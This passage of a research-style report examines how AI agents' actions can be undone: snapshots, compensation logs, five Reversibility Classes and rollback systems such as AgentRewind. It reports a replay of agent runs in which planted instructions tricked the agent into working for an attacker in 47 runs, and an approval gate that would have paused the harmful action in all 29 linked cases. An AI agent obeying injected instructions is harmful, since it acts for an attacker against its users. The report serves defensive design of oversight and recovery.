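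The main danger is that restoring an old copy can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then edited too. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's change:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole old file | Erased the later work | Erased the later work |
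| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file alone |

The merge compares three versions of the file, from before the agent's edit, just after it, and now, so it can often separate the agent's change from everyone else's. Where it can't, a person has to decide.

Databases have the same problem. In another test, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row. Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, which records successive versions of a project. A contributor had saved a version after the agent saved its own. The usual undo command steps back one version, so it removed the contributor's version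 from the project's history and left the agent's.

Restoring a busy database from a snapshot erases all the work recorded since the snapshot was taken, so the loss grows with the snapshot's age. A firm that keeps snapshots for 90 days therefore has a recovery window shorter than 90 days, because after a week or two, restoring one may do more damage than the error did.

### Compensation

Compensation reverses the agent's actions one by one and leaves everything else in place. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s, where a "saga" is a long job split into steps, each paired with another step that offsets it. Guo and colleagues use it for databases that offer no snapshots of their own. A program sits between the agent and the database and handles each request as follows:

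1. It checks whether it can undo the request, and rejects the request if it can't.
2. It saves the rows that the request is about to change or delete.
3. It carries out the request and notes which rows this affected.
4. It adds a matching undo action to a log.

Saving the rows and changing them form a single operation, so the database never makes a change without keeping the old values. To roll back, the program runs the undo actions in reverse order. If an agent raises a price from $10 to $12 and then to $15, undoing the latest change first returns the price to $12 and then to $10. Undoing the earliest change first would set the price to $10 and then to $12, instead of restoring the original $10.

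This method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. Waghmare and Sufi tested a partial remedy that restores a row's old value only if the row still holds the value the agent gave it. This protects later changes better than a snapshot does, though it can leave some of the agent's errors for a person to fix.

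The first step also limits what an agent can do, because a system that rejected everything it couldn't undo would never send an email.

### Which actions can an agent undo?

An agent's owner needs to know beforehand which actions can be undone to set sensible limits. Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes and have rated 536 tools that agents can use, each a single operation such as reading a file or making a payment.

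| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
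| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible, as when data has leaked | Never act without approval | 115 |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever is acting already has the power to put that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS's data met the first condition but not the second, because only Railway could restore it. Knight's trades did not meet the third condition, because other traders had already acted on them.

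Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. This share probably overstates how often agents do something irreversible, because Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by the worst it can do. A tool that can run almost any change to a database is in R4 even if agents mostly use it for small corrections. They also put unknown tools in R4 by default, which is cautious but leads to more requests for approval.

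The same action can also belong in different classes depending on the circumstances, so a single label for "close tab" cannot cover every case. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unfinished text. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three, while a page that saved every keystroke restored everything.

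The labels need better checking. One of the two authors rated 148 tools from a sample of 150. Only 75 ratings matched the published label, and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, yet the reviewer gave that rating to only two tools. The review is weak evidence, because an AI proposed most of the ratings and the reviewer approved them in batches. The disagreement doesn't show which set of labels is right, but an R1 label alone isn't enough reason for an owner to let an agent act freely.

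#### Testing the classes on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of these runs, the test's designers had planted instructions meant to trick the agent into working for an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action in 29 of them.

They then worked out where a gate that holds an action until a person approves it would have paused the agent. The gate used the five classes and one extra rule: after the agent has read any data, an action that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This gate would have paused the agent at the harmful action in all 29 runs. A rule based only on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18.

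The entire improvement depends on how the gate treats web pages. Opening a page can leak data through its address, so the gate treated it as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted opening a page as ordinary reading instead, the gate also caught only 18.

The gate would have required 1,904 approvals across the 1,209 runs that contained no attack, against 1,895 for the simpler rule. Catching more attacks would therefore have added only nine approvals in these runs, but both rules would have interrupted someone about 1.6 times per task. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so the test doesn't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

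### Agents that rewind their own work

Two systems from 2026 let an agent return to an earlier point in its task and try again. Their designers wanted agents to finish more tasks, so the results measure how well agents recover from mistakes inside a test environment and provide little evidence about harm to outsiders.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's files and context each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that point and adds the note to the context.

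AgentRewind was tested on 82 purpose-built engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each attempt, an automatic checker told the agent which requirement had failed first. The test included three alternatives: carrying on from the current state, starting again with notes from earlier attempts, and having another model block unsafe actions. AgentRewind did best. With GPT-5.4, it completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for an agent that carried on from the current state.

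In one task, an agent had to repair software for reading astronomy images and make a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files untouched. It chose a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate the damaged files, but the new contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started again got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and failed 26 times. AgentRewind went back to the moment before the agent made the catalogue, kept the repairs, restored the files and finished the task.

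The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 70.8% for starting again. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues gave 50 failed runs a second attempt. AgentRewind succeeded on 30% of them, compared with 8% for carrying on.

Restoring only part of the state was risky. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, its success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for an agent that never rewound. An agent restored this way has no record in its context of changes that are still in its files.

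Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, divide rollback into when to go back, how far to go and what to remember. The agent can ask for a review at any time, and a reviewing model also checks the agent's work every few actions in case the agent has missed an error. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest saved point without the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. It keeps general lessons but drops claims about the current situation. For instance, an agent may remember that the key is in the drawer, but not that it is holding the key.

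They tested this on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search). They compared it with five other methods, including an agent with no recovery step, agents that reflect on their errors without undoing them, and an earlier rollback system. The table gives the average success rate over the three tests:

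| Model | Best of the five other methods | Rollback with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The gains are modest, between 3.04 and 6.57 percentage points. The new method scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored about two points below Reflexion, a method that only reflects. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit left too few steps to benefit from going back.

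Rollback and reflection each contributed. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded in 76.8% of tasks, compared with 70.5% for reflection alone and 69.4% for rollback alone. Rolling back more often did not guarantee success. The earlier rollback system went back about three times per task, compared with roughly once for the new one, but with DeepSeek-V3 the earlier system did worse on all three tests than an agent with no recovery step.

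Both systems work only if something detects the error. Zhuang and colleagues' checker reported each failed requirement, but PocketOS had no such checker. The scheduled reviews that Yu and colleagues use are closer to what a real deployment needs, although a model reviewing work by a similar model may miss the same errors.

### Why restoring an agent does not recall a payment

Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and then deletes the wrong folder. Restoring the agent's computer from a snapshot taken at the start of the task brings back the folder and removes the payment from the agent's memory. The supplier still has the $500, because the snapshot didn't cover the bank's records. Zhai and colleagues note more generally that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world.

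AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that restoring an agent can even make it pay twice, because it words its new request differently and the bank treats it as a new payment.

The usual remedy is to keep a list of the agent's outside actions through the rollback, so that the agent or its software can see what has already happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews such systems and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile actions that have already reached an outside service. A person or program still has to compare the restored agent's records with the bank's before the agent resumes.

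Research on undoing an agent's outside effects, such as a payment, is rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory. Ding and colleagues say that undoing outside effects is rarer still, but give no separate count.

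The figure of 27 is approximate. When two people labelled a sample independently, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. Even if the true number were twice as high, rollback would be far less common than retrieval. Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it required. Their survey ended in June 2026, before AgentRewind and Planarian appeared. AgentRewind rescued 30% of failed runs, which begins to fill that gap, but only for files.

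### Choosing an undo period

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 20 records a minute, day and night, and soft delete keeps each record for 48 hours. Let $n$ be the number of deletions per minute, $t$ the time since the error began and $U$ the undo period, both in minutes. The number of records that someone can still recover is

$$n \times \min(t,\ U)$$

The agent deletes 28,800 records a day, so the results are:

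| When someone notices | Records deleted | Still recoverable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a daily review, after 24 hours | 28,800 | 28,800 | 0 |
| After a weekend, 72 hours | 86,400 | 57,600 | 28,800 |
| After a week | 201,600 | 57,600 | 144,000 |

A daily review allows every record to be recovered, with 24 hours to spare for the oldest deletions. If the error goes unnoticed for a week, only 57,600 of the 201,600 deleted records (29%) are still recoverable. Reviewing only on weekdays can lose a third of the records if the error starts just after Friday morning's review and nobody looks again until Monday morning.

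The undo period should therefore last at least as long as the longest gap between reviews plus the time needed to respond. With a 72-hour gap over the weekend and a day to investigate and restore, the undo period would be 96 hours, twice Railway's. A public holiday would add another day.

If staff discover the error after a week and switch the agent off, the cleanup program will still destroy records as their 48 hours run out, at the same 20 a minute. It would destroy another 6,000 during a five-hour investigation. The staff should therefore pause the cleanup program too, ideally before they start looking for the cause. They can then take as long as they need to find it.

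### What delay costs

A longer undo period protects against errors that take longer to find, such as the false police tip that Anthropic discovered after 72 days. Storage is often the smallest cost. If an agent rightly deletes 20 records a minute and the system keeps them for 30 days, it holds 864,000 deleted records. At 10 kilobytes each, they take up less than 9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If each record is a 100-megabyte video, the total is 86 terabytes, and a shorter period may make sense.

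Delay can also slow work down, mainly because people have to wait, since the software adds little time. Chen and colleagues found that staging shortened tasks by about a quarter, but they didn't count the time spent waiting for approval. For some actions, waiting is harmful. If an agent cancels a former employee's access, a 48-hour delay leaves that access open for two more days. The cancellation should take effect at once, since an administrator can easily restore access if the agent has made a mistake.

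Long undo periods conflict more seriously with privacy. EU law gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay in many circumstances. A 48-hour undo period is unlikely to cause trouble, but keeping everything for a year would be hard to defend. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting a record is often not enough, because the same fact may survive in logs, summaries and copies that the agent made. They also describe audit logs that nobody can alter, which help people reconstruct an error but make it impossible to honour a request for erasure.

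Rolling back to last week's snapshot also restores any data the firm has since erased at someone's request. To erase it again, the firm needs a separate list of erasure requests that identifies the records without repeating their contents.

Approvals avoid these storage and privacy problems but take up people's attention, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the approval gate would have interrupted all but 119 of the 770 ordinary tasks the agent completed. Reading all 1,904 requests at 20 seconds each would take more than ten hours.

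Waghmare and Sufi also tested saving the old state first, since an agent that can restore a file exactly doesn't need permission to change it. This removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Only 15 recorded actions qualified, all of them additions to private files, and 14 were in the runs that contained attacks. Saving copies should help much more with a coding agent, which spends most of its time editing files. An agent that mainly books, pays and sends messages would still need approvals, or a budget that limits what it can do without them.
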